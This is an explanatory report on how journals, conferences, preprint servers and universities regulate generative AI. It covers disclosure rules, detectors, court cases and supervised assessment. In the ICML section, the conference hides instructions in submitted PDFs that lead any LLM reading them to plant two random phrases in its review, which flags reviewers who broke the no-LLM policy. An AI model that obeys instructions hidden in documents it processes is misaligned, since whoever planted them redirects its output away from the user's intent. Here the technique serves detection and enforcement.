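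Authorship also involves consent, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, makes this argument in legal terms. Its position, which one journal reprints in its *Generative AI Policy*, is that an AI tool is not a legal entity and therefore cannot declare whether it has a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. The problem had already come up in 2022, when researchers tried to list GPT-3 as an author of a paper it had written about itself. They had trouble with the field for the author's telephone number, and they asked GPT-3 whether it had any conflicts of interest.

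This is a strong argument about who can be listed as an author, but it doesn't support a ban on AI text. A human author can take responsibility for a paragraph she didn't write, just as she does for the output of a statistics package. To justify its wider rule, *Science* also argued that the chatbot's many errors could enter the literature, and that scientists who let it prepare their literature reviews might not give results the context and scrutiny they deserve. Both are reasons to check AI text carefully, but whether they justify refusing it depends on how many authors can be trusted to check it.

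### ICML's ban and its clarification

The 2023 call for papers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field that produced chatbots, also prohibited LLM-generated text unless it was part of a paper's experimental analysis. Researchers objected at once. VentureBeat quoted a doctoral student in Toronto who used such tools as a non-native English speaker and could not understand a blanket ban on something with both legitimate and nefarious uses.

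ICML's *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* narrowed the ban to text that a model had produced entirely. Authors could still use an LLM to edit or polish their own sentences, as they would use Grammarly or a machine translation system. That answered most of the student's objection, although a model asked to polish a sentence may well write a new one.

The programme chairs gave caution as their main reason. ChatGPT had been out for less than two months, and nobody had settled whether its output was novel or derived from existing work, or who owned it. The user, the developer and the people whose writing had trained the model could all have a claim. Because the answers would affect reviewing and therefore people's careers, the chairs prohibited generated text for one year and promised to revisit the question. The University of Hong Kong made a similar case for its interim ban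 a few weeks later.

ICML's chairs acknowledged that it was difficult to tell whether a model had written a passage, and said they would investigate a paper only if someone raised a significant concern about it. They would then follow the same procedure as for suspected plagiarism. The ban therefore mainly constrained authors who intended to obey it, because those who used ChatGPT competently ran almost no risk of being caught.

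### *Science* changes its rule

*Science* gave up its ban on 16 November 2023, less than ten months after announcing it. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) sets out the new conditions. Authors may use AI as a component of their research or as an aid in writing and presenting the manuscript, if they do the following:

- They report the use in both the cover letter and the acknowledgements.
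- They give details in the methods section, including the full prompt, the tool and its version.
- They answer for the accuracy of the work, make sure that it contains no plagiarism, cite all sources properly and check for bias that the AI may have introduced.

Editors can still reject a manuscript if they think the authors used AI inappropriately. AI still cannot be an author, and papers may not cite sources written even partly by an AI tool.

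Thorp and the executive editor, Valda Vinson, explained the change in an accompanying commentary. Their journals had always accepted AI as a research tool if authors disclosed it in the methods section, they wrote, but had taken "a very restrictive stance" on text and figures while they waited to see which uses scientists would find permissible. In the meantime several organisations had changed their policies, including the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow. Thorp and Vinson appealed to consensus and did not argue that chatbots had become more accurate since January or that the ban had been impossible to enforce.

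The conditions are stricter than those at most universities. Yeshiva students, for example, do not have to include their prompts on the university's form, while an author at *Science* must supply them in full. This requirement is reasonable for a single analysis but much less practical for a researcher who has a chatbot correct her English paragraph by paragraph and ends up with dozens of prompts.

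### What authors must disclose, and where

The rule that spread among journals was that researchers must disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for the work. According to *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), ICMJE and COPE adopted guidelines in 2023 that bar AI from being listed as an author and require researchers to clearly declare its use. Most journals that require a declaration ask for it in the paper, usually in the methods section, just before the references or in the acknowledgements. A few ask for it only in the cover letter or the submission system, where readers don't see it.

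Publishers also differ on whether authors must disclose AI language correction. According to the comparison of publishers' rules in HKU's *GPT (Ghost-Penman-Typist)*, the *Nature* journals exempt AI-assisted improvements to human-written text, including changes to grammar, spelling, punctuation, readability and tone. Authors must document other uses of an LLM in the manuscript. Elsevier permits AI only for improving readability and language, and wants authors to disclose that use too.

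Journals differ on whether a researcher may have a chatbot outline her paper and correct its grammar, and on what she must disclose. At a *Nature* journal she would have to disclose the outline but not the correction. Elsevier's wording would allow the correction if she disclosed it, but probably not the outline, because planning an argument goes beyond improving its language. *Science* would allow both if she disclosed both. If one journal rejects her paper and she submits it to another, she may have to rewrite her disclosure statement, or find that something she has already done is not allowed.

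Almost all journals and publishers restrict AI images more than AI text. Elsevier does not let authors create or alter images in a manuscript with generative AI, the *Nature* journals do not permit AI images, and *Science* requires explicit permission from the editors, which it grants mostly for papers about AI itself. *Science* linked its position to copyright law and industry standards, which were still developing. A more basic reason is probably that a figure is often the evidence, as with a photograph of cells under a microscope, and an image generator can produce a convincing one without any experiment. If AI rewords a sentence about real data, the data are still there to check.

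Reviewers also face tighter limits, because they work with other people's unpublished manuscripts. *Science* bars them from using AI since this "could breach the confidentiality of the manuscript". A reviewer who pastes a paper into an ordinary chatbot account hands it to a company, just as a lecturer does when pasting in a student's essay. An LLM that runs on the reviewer's own computer would largely avoid this problem. But using AI also raises the question of who should judge the paper, and ICML had to deal with both issues in 2026.

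### Whether the rules changed what authors do

He and Bu, at Peking University, have carried out the largest test of these policies. It covers 5,114 journals from the top quarter of their fields by citation ranking, and 5,235,012 papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, about 70 percent of the journals had an AI policy for authors. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 prohibited AI and two allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu found no policy for the other 1,529. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, bringing the share to roughly 85 percent. Outright bans remained very rare.

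The study uses the adjectives in abstracts to estimate how much AI text a group of papers contains. Chatbots use certain words more often than people do, so those words become more common as the share of AI abstracts grows. Suppose a word appears in 1 percent of human abstracts and 11 percent of AI abstracts. If it appears in 3 percent of one month's abstracts, the best guess from that word is that AI wrote a fifth of them. He and Bu did this for all adjectives together and found the share of AI text that made the observed frequencies most likely.

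The estimated share rose steeply from 2023 in journals with and without policies. He and Bu found no significant difference in monthly growth between the two groups, whether they looked at all papers or divided them by discipline, country or open access. Growth was fastest in the physical sciences, in journals that are mostly open access and among authors from countries where English is not the main language, especially China. Two other word-based estimates agreed closely with the main one. The commercial detector ZeroGPT, used on only 30 abstracts a month, agreed less well.

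The stronger evidence against the policies is how few papers disclose AI use. He and Bu searched the full text of 164,579 papers for statements about AI help with writing. Of the 75,172 published since 2023, 76 had one, about one in a thousand. The rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025, but by then the estimated share of AI text was still about 40 times as high. Two-thirds of the disclosures came from journals with AI policies. About 70 percent of all the journals had such a policy, so this is roughly what one would expect if the policies had no effect on disclosure, though the journals in the full-text sample may have been a different mix.

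Some of this gap is not rule-breaking, because the method cannot distinguish a paper that a chatbot wrote from one whose grammar it corrected, and some journals exempt correction from disclosure. The method also gives an estimate for a group of papers, so it cannot identify individual papers that did not disclose AI use. The count of 76 covers statements in the methods section and the acknowledgements, so it may have missed declarations in the separate section before the references that many journals prescribe. It also leaves out anything that authors told only the editor. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites a review of more than 2,000 medical education articles that found a higher rate, with statements in 2.5 percent of them. That is still far below the 81 percent of 816 researchers in a 2024 survey who had used AI for some part of their research.

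He and Bu admit that their method may mistake formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI text. Such errors could make the estimate too high, but they don't easily explain its rise, because the same people were writing in the same style in 2021.

The comparison between journals is harder to interpret. He and Bu do not know when each journal adopted its policy, so a journal that adopted one in December 2024 is counted as having had it throughout, and a policy takes months to affect published papers. More importantly, nearly all of these policies allow AI use, and He and Bu recognise that requiring disclosure was never likely to reduce it. Only 27 journals had bans, too few to analyse separately, so the study can't show whether a ban like the one *Science* abandoned would have worked.

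He and Bu followed the rule themselves. Their paper names the models they used to classify policies, find disclosures and polish the language, and they take responsibility for the result.

### Why authors keep quiet

He and Bu did not ask authors why they had not disclosed using AI, but suggested possible reasons, such as confusion about the rules and fear of stricter reviewers. Ahmetoglu and colleagues collected research on the question and sorted the obstacles to disclosure into social, cognitive and emotional ones.

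The social obstacle to disclosure is that people think less of those who admit to using AI. In one study, observers rated employees who used AI help as less competent and less motivated than those who got help from a person. Reviewers are also suspicious of manuscripts that mention AI. Authors who disclose therefore take a risk they could avoid by saying nothing, and journals usually can't detect undisclosed use.

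Memory is a less obvious obstacle to disclosure. People who did creative tasks partly with AI often could not correctly say a week later which ideas or sentences had been their own. A paper can take a year to write, so an honest author who fills in a statement on the day of submission may leave things out, and the requirement at *Science* to provide full prompts is very hard to meet from memory. Guilt about having used AI at all is an emotional obstacle, and among students it is associated with less willingness to report that use.

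Ahmetoglu and colleagues point out that publishers ask authors to disclose AI use beyond language editing but give them little guidance on what to write in the disclosure.

DAISY is a digital form that asks authors what they used AI for and then drafts a disclosure statement. To design it, researchers examined the policies of 11 large publishers and disclosure statements from recent papers, and worked with 11 academics. They then had 31 authors write a statement with the form and without it. The DAISY statements were on average 127 characters longer, about one extra sentence, and covered more of the points that a complete statement should contain. Authors preferred a draft that they could edit. The researchers were surprised that authors were no less comfortable with the fuller statements.

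This is good evidence that a form improves statements people have already agreed to write. It is little evidence about authors who write none, who are by far the larger group in He and Bu's data. More complete statements are also not necessarily more accurate, since DAISY relies on what the author reports.

Some conferences have instead tried punishing authors who don't disclose AI use. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) announced for 2026 that it would reject papers without review if their authors used LLMs extensively and did not disclose it. This gives authors a reason to disclose only if the conference can detect undisclosed use. Careless authors who leave invented references in their papers are the easiest to catch.

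### ICML's reviewers and the hidden instructions

By 2025 ICML was reconsidering its ban on AI in peer review. Some senior members thought a complete ban unrealistic, while others feared that reviewers would leave the whole review to a chatbot. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme chairs surveyed past reviewers in November. In the second of two surveys, about 40 percent strongly preferred a ban on LLMs, about 30 percent strongly preferred permission, and roughly half, as authors, would not allow LLMs to be used in reviewing their own papers. These figures are rough because only 74 of 500 people responded.

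The ICML chairs adopted two policies at once. Under Policy A, a reviewer may not use LLMs at any stage, apart from those built into tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Under Policy B, a reviewer may use an LLM to understand the paper, find related work and polish a review. To keep the judgment with the reviewer, Policy B forbids asking the LLM for a summary, for strengths and weaknesses or for questions to the authors. To protect confidentiality, it allows a reviewer to upload a paper only to a tool that does not train on the data and limits how long it stores them, though the chairs admitted that they could not realistically enforce the choice of tool.

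Authors could require Policy A for their papers, but any of them who also reviewed then had to be willing to follow it. Authors also had to nominate one author from each paper as a reviewer, whom ICML calls a reciprocal reviewer. The chairs did not assign Policy A to anyone who had strongly preferred Policy B.

To check for reviews written by LLMs, the chairs hid an instruction in each PDF before sending the papers out. The instruction, which a person would not see but an LLM would read, was to include in the review two phrases that the chairs had drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any given pair is less than one in ten billion, so a review that contained both phrases had almost certainly come from a chatbot. A person also looked at every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it. The chairs put the probability of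 having wrongly flagged even one review under Policy A at 0.0001.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reported in March that ICML had detected LLM use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. ICML deleted these reviews and removed 51 of the reviewers from the conference because they had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers whose authors had nominated them, about 2 percent of all submissions.

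The 795 were about 1 percent of all reviews, but that understates the problem because the total includes reviews under Policy B. The trick worked only on reviewers who gave the PDF to a chatbot and copied out the answer. It was public knowledge for almost the whole review period and easy for anyone who knew of it to avoid, and in tests the models did not always follow the hidden instruction. The true number of violations must have been higher, though nobody knows by how much.

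Rejecting a paper for its author's conduct as a reviewer is a harsh penalty, and it presumably also hit co-authors who had done nothing wrong. The chairs said they were not judging the quality of the reviews. The case for the penalty is that these reviewers were offered a choice, accepted the stricter rule and broke it anyway. Hundreds of them did so, although few rules on generative AI have been this clear to the people they applied to.

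### Preprint servers and the number of papers

Disclosure rules do not limit the number of submissions, which became the main problem for preprint servers, the websites where researchers post papers before peer review. arXiv, the largest, serves mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. It permits AI tools if authors report significant use and take full responsibility for the contents. Its volunteer moderators check that submissions are proper research but do not peer review them.

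SocArXiv, a smaller server for the social sciences, responded with its own moratorium. According to its director, Cohen (2026), it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators and partly to gain time to write a policy. The moratorium was based on topic, regardless of who or what had written the paper. The policy followed in March 2026.

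arXiv tightened its rules in steps, which Gault (2026) lists. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, because it was receiving too many low-effort ones by LLMs. From January 2026 new authors needed an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had previously been enough. In May arXiv announced that it would suspend authors for a year if they submitted unchecked AI output.

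arXiv's one-year suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026). Examples are references to papers that do not exist, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. All co-authors are normally responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. Afterwards, some may have to get about three papers through peer review elsewhere before arXiv treats them normally again. Sigurðsson said arXiv was enforcing old standards, not introducing a new rule. Authors are suspended for failing to check their text, not for failing to disclose AI use, which makes the policy much easier to apply because anyone can look up whether a reference exists. Critics in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) still doubted that arXiv's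 staff could check so many papers.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explained the decision by reporting that submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the latter had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Moderators used to restrict only people who submitted far more than one person could plausibly write, but AI has made it unclear how much that is. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what good practice should be and improves its moderation.

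Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed "a relatively small proportion of authors" for a large number of low-quality papers, which can delay everyone else's by days or weeks. Many were "thin papers of narrow scope", or several papers cut from one study. A submission cap suits this problem because moderators can enforce it without proving that anyone used AI. But it also applies to a mathematician who has three good papers ready in the same month and wrote them all herself.

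arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4 percent more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3 percent a month over the previous two years. One month is too little to judge the cap by, and the total might have been higher without it. But if most of the growth comes from people who submit one or two papers a month, a limit of two will not stop it.

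## Checking the conditions: acknowledgment, detectors and supervised exams

arXiv can enforce its cap because anyone can count submissions. The conditions that universities set for students are harder to check, because they concern what a student did at her desk: whether she kept to the permitted uses, declared them and verified the result. A university can take her word for it, look for traces in the essay, or have her do the work where someone can watch.

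### Why students don't declare

Many universities now ask for a declaration of AI use, and Princeton and Georgetown ask for a detailed one, according to QS Insights Magazine. But far fewer students declare AI use than use it. At King's Business School in London, which put a compulsory AI declaration on its coursework cover sheets, up to 74 percent of students failed to declare their use, according to *Addressing student non-compliance in AI use declarations* (2024) by Chahna Gonsalves, who teaches marketing there. In a 2026 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, 94 percent of students said they used generative AI to support assessed work, according to edCentral's *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (2026). That 94 percent includes students who only used a chatbot to explain a concept, which many rules would not require them to declare.

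Gonsalves's students feared penalties, found the guidelines unclear and saw lecturers enforce them unevenly. A better form could fix some of that, but it would do less to change the attitude Litvinaite, in *Academic Integrity and AI*, found among students at the London School of Economics (LSE). Those students agreed that academic integrity meant following the rules but did not feel strongly bound by them, especially when a rule seemed to hold back their learning or had no equivalent in working life. They were also more tempted to cheat if they believed many others were doing so.

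Experiments suggest that people have some reason to fear declaring AI use. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, in which people who disclosed using AI for a task were trusted less than those who did not. The tasks ranged from communications to data analysis and art, and the people judged included supervisors, subordinates and professors. Students' trust in a professor, for example, was about 16 percent lower when the professor disclosed grading with AI.

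Schilke and Reimann found that making disclosure compulsory did not remove the trust penalty. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate. People whose AI use was exposed by someone else lost even more trust than those who admitted it. That seems to favour honesty, but only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose a student would lose three times as much trust through exposure as through a declaration. She would still expect to lose less by staying silent if she put the chance of exposure below one in three.

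The little evidence on marks is more reassuring than the evidence on trust. LSE's *AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses* compared students in two courses who declared AI use with those who declared none and found no significant difference in grades. The comparison can't show whether AI helps, because any students who used it without declaring it were grouped with those who didn't use it. But it gives no sign that markers penalised students for declaring AI use.

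Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), a report on British higher education, concluded that almost every institution has an AI policy but almost none of the policies work, and that declarations "may be making things worse". Declarations could do this by drawing attention to students who fill them in truthfully, while students who used AI but leave the form blank appear to have worked without it. The report also found that students use AI very differently when they know that someone will hold them to account.

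A different weakness of the duty to check AI output is that students may be unable to do it. Ellis and Dégallier Rochat (2026), in *Is your university's responsible AI policy undermining your students' learning?*, point out that policies expect students to spot errors in text optimised to sound plausible, and to avoid plagiarism while using a tool that does not reliably track its sources. A lecturer can often spot the errors, but a first-year student usually can't, because she is taking the course to acquire the knowledge she would need.

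### What a detector measures

Turnitin's similarity report points to a source that a student can read and dispute, while an AI detector provides only a score. Goldbach (2026), who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, writes in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that a matched sentence with a publication date held up in a hearing, but a detector cannot show why it flagged a text.

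Early detectors relied largely on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts each next word of a text. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has lower perplexity than human writing. Many newer detectors are classifiers, models trained on large collections of human and AI text to tell the two apart. Turnitin's detector splits an essay into overlapping segments, scores each one and reports the share of the text that it attributes to AI. A score of 100 percent therefore means that the detector classified all of the text as AI-written, not that the classification is certain to be correct.

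In the best-known failure, a test cited by Goldbach, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of 91 essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. The detectors treat low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict the text, as a sign of AI writing. People writing in a second language often produce such text because they use common words and simple sentences. The test dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence about the detectors that universities can buy now.

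Even an accurate detector is poorly suited to conditional permission, because it identifies AI text, not unauthorised or undeclared use. The student discussed earlier has a chatbot outline her essay and correct the grammar. If her lecturer has forbidden the outline but allowed the correction, the detector has no AI wording from the outline to find, and it may well flag the corrected sentences.

### A thousand essays

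A detector makes most sense where AI is forbidden altogether. Suppose 1,000 students have to write an essay without AI, and 200 of them hand in one that a chatbot wrote. Turnitin has said that its detector misses about 15 percent of AI text, which the company accepts in order to keep false alarms on whole documents below 1 percent. If both figures are right and false alarms reach the full 1 percent, the detector flags 170 of the 200 AI essays and eight of the other 800. If the university accuses everyone whose essay was flagged, eight of the 178 accused students, or 4.5 percent, are innocent.

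The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Innocent students accused | All students accused | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 178 | 4.5% |
| 5% | 40 | 210 | 19% |
| 21% | 168 | 338 | 50% |
| 61% | 488 | 658 | 74% |

The last row uses the 2023 figure for non-native writers, so it would apply only if the detector were old and everyone in the course wrote in a second language.

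The share of accused students who are innocent also depends on how many students cheat. If only 50 of the 1,000 use a chatbot, a detector with the same stated rates catches about 43 of them and wrongly flags nine or ten others, so 18 percent of the accused are innocent. A university that has persuaded most of its students not to cheat should therefore trust a flag less.

With a one percent false-positive rate, a student who submits 40 honest essays over a degree has a one-in-three chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, if the errors fall at random. They probably don't, because a student whose ordinary style resembles a chatbot's may be flagged repeatedly, and a committee could easily mistake the repetition for proof of cheating.

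### Better detectors, fewer users

Some detectors have improved a great deal. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on nearly 2,000 human-written passages and AI-written counterparts. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even when the AI text had been rewritten by a "humanizer", software meant to help it escape detection. The open-source detector did far worse. The passages included news articles, restaurant reviews and extracts from novels but no student essays, so the result may not fully apply to first-year students writing in a second language.

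In an earlier test of weaker tools, Mike Perkins and colleagues found in 2024 that detectors correctly identified 39.5 percent of AI text, and only about 22 percent after simple changes such as adding spelling mistakes. The two studies are compatible because they tested different products at different times. A university that wants to use a detector needs to know how well that product works on its own students' writing, and few universities publish such results.

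Several universities have switched off AI detection. Vanderbilt University in Tennessee did so in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and calculated that a 1 percent error rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. Australian Catholic University stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about nine in ten of them related to AI, and had dismissed roughly a quarter of all referrals. The University of Cape Town switched off detection in October 2025 and Curtin University in January 2026.

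Díaz and colleagues call the obsession with detection a dead end, partly because they think AI text is becoming indistinguishable from human writing. The Chicago test is evidence against that, at least for text a chatbot wrote from start to finish. The harm of false accusations and the poor fit between detectors and conditional rules are better reasons to switch a detector off.

### What courts want to see

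In the disputes that have reached a judge, the detector has mattered less than the other evidence and the way the institution handled it.

In December 2023, two pupils at Hingham High School in Massachusetts submitted a documentary script about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. Their history teacher, Susan Petrie, said she had allowed AI for brainstorming but not for the notes, the script or the final project. Turnitin flagged parts of the script. Petrie then found large pasted passages in the document's revision history. One pupil, called RNH in the court papers, had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while other students spent between seven and nine hours. The footnotes cited books that do not exist, one of them by "Doe, Jane". According to the school, RNH admitted that he had copied text from Grammarly, a grammar checker that can also generate text, and described his prompt.

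RNH received zeros on two of the project's six parts and a Saturday detention. His parents sued, asking the court to clear his record and raise his grade for the year from a C-plus to a B. They argued that the school had not properly explained its AI rules. The handbook did not mention AI, but it did forbid "unauthorized use of technology", and RNH had attended a lesson on citing AI, though he said he thought it applied only to English class. Levenson (2024), in *Harris v. Adams*, refused to order the changes before a trial. He found that any student in RNH's position would have understood that copying the text broke the rules, and doubted that courts should second-guess teachers on grades.

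The ruling was preliminary and the punishment mild, so it settles little about harder cases. According to LCW's *Court upholds public school's discipline for student's AI use*, the judge thought it impossible to know whether one mark would affect a college application.

Adelphi University in New York had much weaker evidence. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after working on it with a tutor from the university's support programme. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100 percent, and his professor gave him a zero and reported him. Newby denied using AI to write it, and two other detectors that his parents tried put the chance of AI writing at 0 percent. The professor reported that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, but that does not establish that AI wrote the essay, because students use Grammarly both to fix commas and to generate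 whole texts.

After Adelphi University found Newby responsible, the professor emailed him that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision. He advised Newby to reply that the essay was not written with AI. Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding in January and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. She held that the email undermined the accusation. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice and ignored his two detector results, and the official who issued the decision also handled his appeal.

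The case shows that a university has to weigh contrary evidence before it relies on a detector. Marber did not decide whether Turnitin's score was right, so the case is not evidence that detectors fail.

Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* describes three more cases that the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for education disputes, decided in summer 2026. A marketing student at Groningen said that ChatGPT had introduced errors into his bibliography while reorganising it, and he could show an earlier version without them. The examination board concluded that AI had invented three works that he cited in the text but did not list. The judge googled them and found all three. He ruled that the student had been careless and could lose marks for it, but could not be punished for fraud.

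A Rotterdam student lost her case after submitting no declaration of AI use for one assignment and an incomplete one for the next. Her programme allowed AI only if students declared their prompts and what they had used. She had also let AI compile whole bibliographies, a task the judge considered part of the work itself. A Maastricht student who denied using AI also lost, because her errors did not appear in the notes she said they came from.

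The Dutch court requires institutions to establish AI fraud "beyond reasonable doubt", while Adelphi's code requires only that the evidence make misconduct more likely than not. At the stated rates used in the calculation above, a flag alone makes guilt about 95 percent likely. That would easily meet Adelphi's standard, but a court strictly applying the reasonable doubt standard should require more evidence. In practice, the judges also had revision histories, old drafts, admissions and invented sources. *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* (Ali, 2026) reports another case with fabricated references, in which a Dubai court upheld the student's dismissal.

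Cases like these mostly involve careless students. A student who checks the references and retypes the text leaves little evidence for a committee. The OIA's *Casework note*, from the body that reviews student complaints in England and Wales, acknowledges that its data cannot show how much AI use goes undetected.

### The AI Assessment Scale and its critics

If universities can't reliably detect breaches, they can at least tell students precisely what a breach is. The AI Assessment Scale, which Perkins, Leon Furze, Jasper Roe and Jason MacVaugh published in 2024 and later revised, gives lecturers five levels to choose from for each task:

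1. *No AI.* Students work without AI in a controlled environment.
2. *AI planning.* They may use it for preparation, such as brainstorming, outlining and initial research, but the final work must show how they developed those ideas themselves.
3. *AI collaboration.* AI may also help to draft and refine the text, and students must evaluate and change what it produces.
4. *Full AI.* Students may use it for any part of the task, and the lecturer judges how well they direct it.
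5. *AI exploration.* Students use AI creatively to solve problems in new ways, often in tasks that they design with the lecturer.

The student needs level 2 for the outline and level 3 for the grammar correction. Level 3 would also let her hand over much of the drafting to AI, so a lecturer who wants to allow only the outline and the grammar correction has to write her own rule.

Thomas Corbin, Phillip Dawson and Danny Liu criticized the whole approach in *Talk Is Cheap* (2025). They distinguish discursive changes to assessment, which alter only what lecturers tell students, from structural ones, which alter the task itself. Putting "level 2" or an amber light on a take-home essay is discursive. The student can still do what she could do before, and the marker doesn't know whether she complied, so the grade is weak evidence of her ability, however clear the instruction was. Having her write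 part of the essay in class, or answer questions about it, is structural, because she can't simply ignore the requirement.

In May 2026, Lancaster University Students' Union recorded comments from 33 students at a meeting on AI. One student saw the number of "Amber AI assignments" as a sign that the department was "struggling to police AI". Twenty-five thought the university was managing AI badly and that its policy was unclear, though students who attend such a meeting are probably unhappier than most.

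Perkins, Roe and Furze answered criticism of this kind in *How (Not) to Use the AI Assessment Scale* (2025). They say the scale is meant to help lecturers redesign tasks and talk with students about AI, not to make assessments secure, and that a lecturer who attaches a level to an unchanged essay is misusing it. Level 1 itself calls for a controlled setting. This is a reasonable defence of the scale as a teaching aid, but it concedes the criticism about grades. Levels 2 and 3 set limits that a lecturer can't check in work done at home, so a mark at either level rests on trust.

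### Sydney's two kinds of assessment

The University of Sydney, where Liu works, has based its two-part system of rules on this distinction. It announced the system in November 2024 and put it into effect in the second semester of 2025.

Secure assessments, which include written exams, practical tests and oral questioning, take place in person and under supervision. The lecturer in charge of the course decides whether students may use AI in them. All other assessments are open. Lecturers can advise students on which uses of AI are helpful in an open task, but they may not prohibit AI.

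Most universities let instructors ban AI in take-home work. The University of Sydney does not, because it considers a ban that nobody can check unfair to the students who obey it. The student with the outline therefore commits no breach in an open essay, even if a detector flags her work. Students need enough secure tasks across the degree to show that they have learned what it is meant to teach.

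The Australian regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency, recommends a similar approach but does not require Sydney's version. In 2024 it asked every institution for a plan to deal with AI. Its September 2025 guidance, *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, says that detecting AI use reliably is all but impossible and describes three routes. A university can secure assessment at chosen points across a whole degree, secure at least one task in every course, or combine the two. An Australian bachelor's degree usually consists of 24 courses, so the second route means at least 24 secure tasks per student. The first needs far fewer, but someone has to make sure that students who choose unusual options still complete them. The guidance is advisory, but the agency also decides whether a university stays registered.

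England's regulator, the Office for Students, took a similar position on 11 November 2026. It expects universities to make assessment secure, which in many cases will mean testing without AI, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to 'protect sector's reputation'* (2026). Goldbach summarises the research behind this, which drew on 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions. Participants reported that a significant proportion of assessments are unsupervised and that students can complete many of them to a high standard with little effort, sometimes within minutes. These are the opinions of people who set and take the assessments, not measurements of cheating. In August, the think tank Policy Exchange had urged universities to end unsupervised remote exams "immediately", according to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests 'immediately',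 urges report* (2026).

### What supervision costs

The most obvious drawback of supervised exams is the staff time they take. Twenty minutes of oral questioning for each of 300 students takes 100 hours, or 200 with a second examiner, not counting marking. Written exams take less time per student but require rooms, invigilators and often computers that block internet access. Misconduct cases also take time, and Erasmus Magazine mentions Dutch committees that spend a great deal of it on suspected fraud. A university that supervises more should have fewer of these cases, but the time saved probably won't offset the extra time spent on examining.

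Goldbach proposes a less resource-intensive option, assessing how students develop and defend their work as well as the finished essay. Hingham's teachers already required pupils to write in a shared document that recorded their edits. The edit history reveals pasted text, but a patient student can type out a chatbot's essay by hand, and some students will dislike having every keystroke recorded.

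Supervision can also make work harder for disabled students. One student at the Lancaster meeting had received, through a government allowance for disabled students, assistive software that uses AI, and did not know whether coursework rules allowed it. For an exam, the university has to decide in advance whether to allow each such program, and provide extra time and separate rooms for students who need them. The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit* reports, citing Newby's family, that he spent hours on his essay with tutors who helped him refine it sentence by sentence. An exam would have spared him the accusation, but he would have had to write without that help. Take-home work checked by a detector is no better for such students, since the expert in that article thinks students with learning differences are especially likely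 to be flagged wrongly.

When supervised exams replace essays, the hardest loss to make up for is extended writing. In a two-hour exam a student can show that she knows the material and can argue a point, but she can't spend three weeks finding sources, discover that her first thesis was wrong and start again. Ellis and Dégallier Rochat quote the academic Jonathan Boymal as saying that "to articulate an argument in writing is to discover what you think". If he is right, an exam is a poor substitute for an essay even when nobody cheats.

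Under Sydney's system, lecturers can still set the long essay as an open task, and students who want the practice will get it. Students who have a chatbot write the essay break no rule, and their lecturers may not find out what those students didn't learn until a secure task tests it.

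## What experiments found about learning with chatbots

Students who have a chatbot write their essays get less writing practice, and opponents of chatbots in schools say these students learn less. Supporters say chatbots can explain things to pupils who have no other tutor. Since 2023, researchers have mostly tested these claims by giving a chatbot to some students but not others, then testing everyone without one. The unaided test matters because the chatbot may have done part of the work during practice.

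Researchers usually report the results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of about 58 percent of it.

### A chatbot that answers and a chatbot that hints

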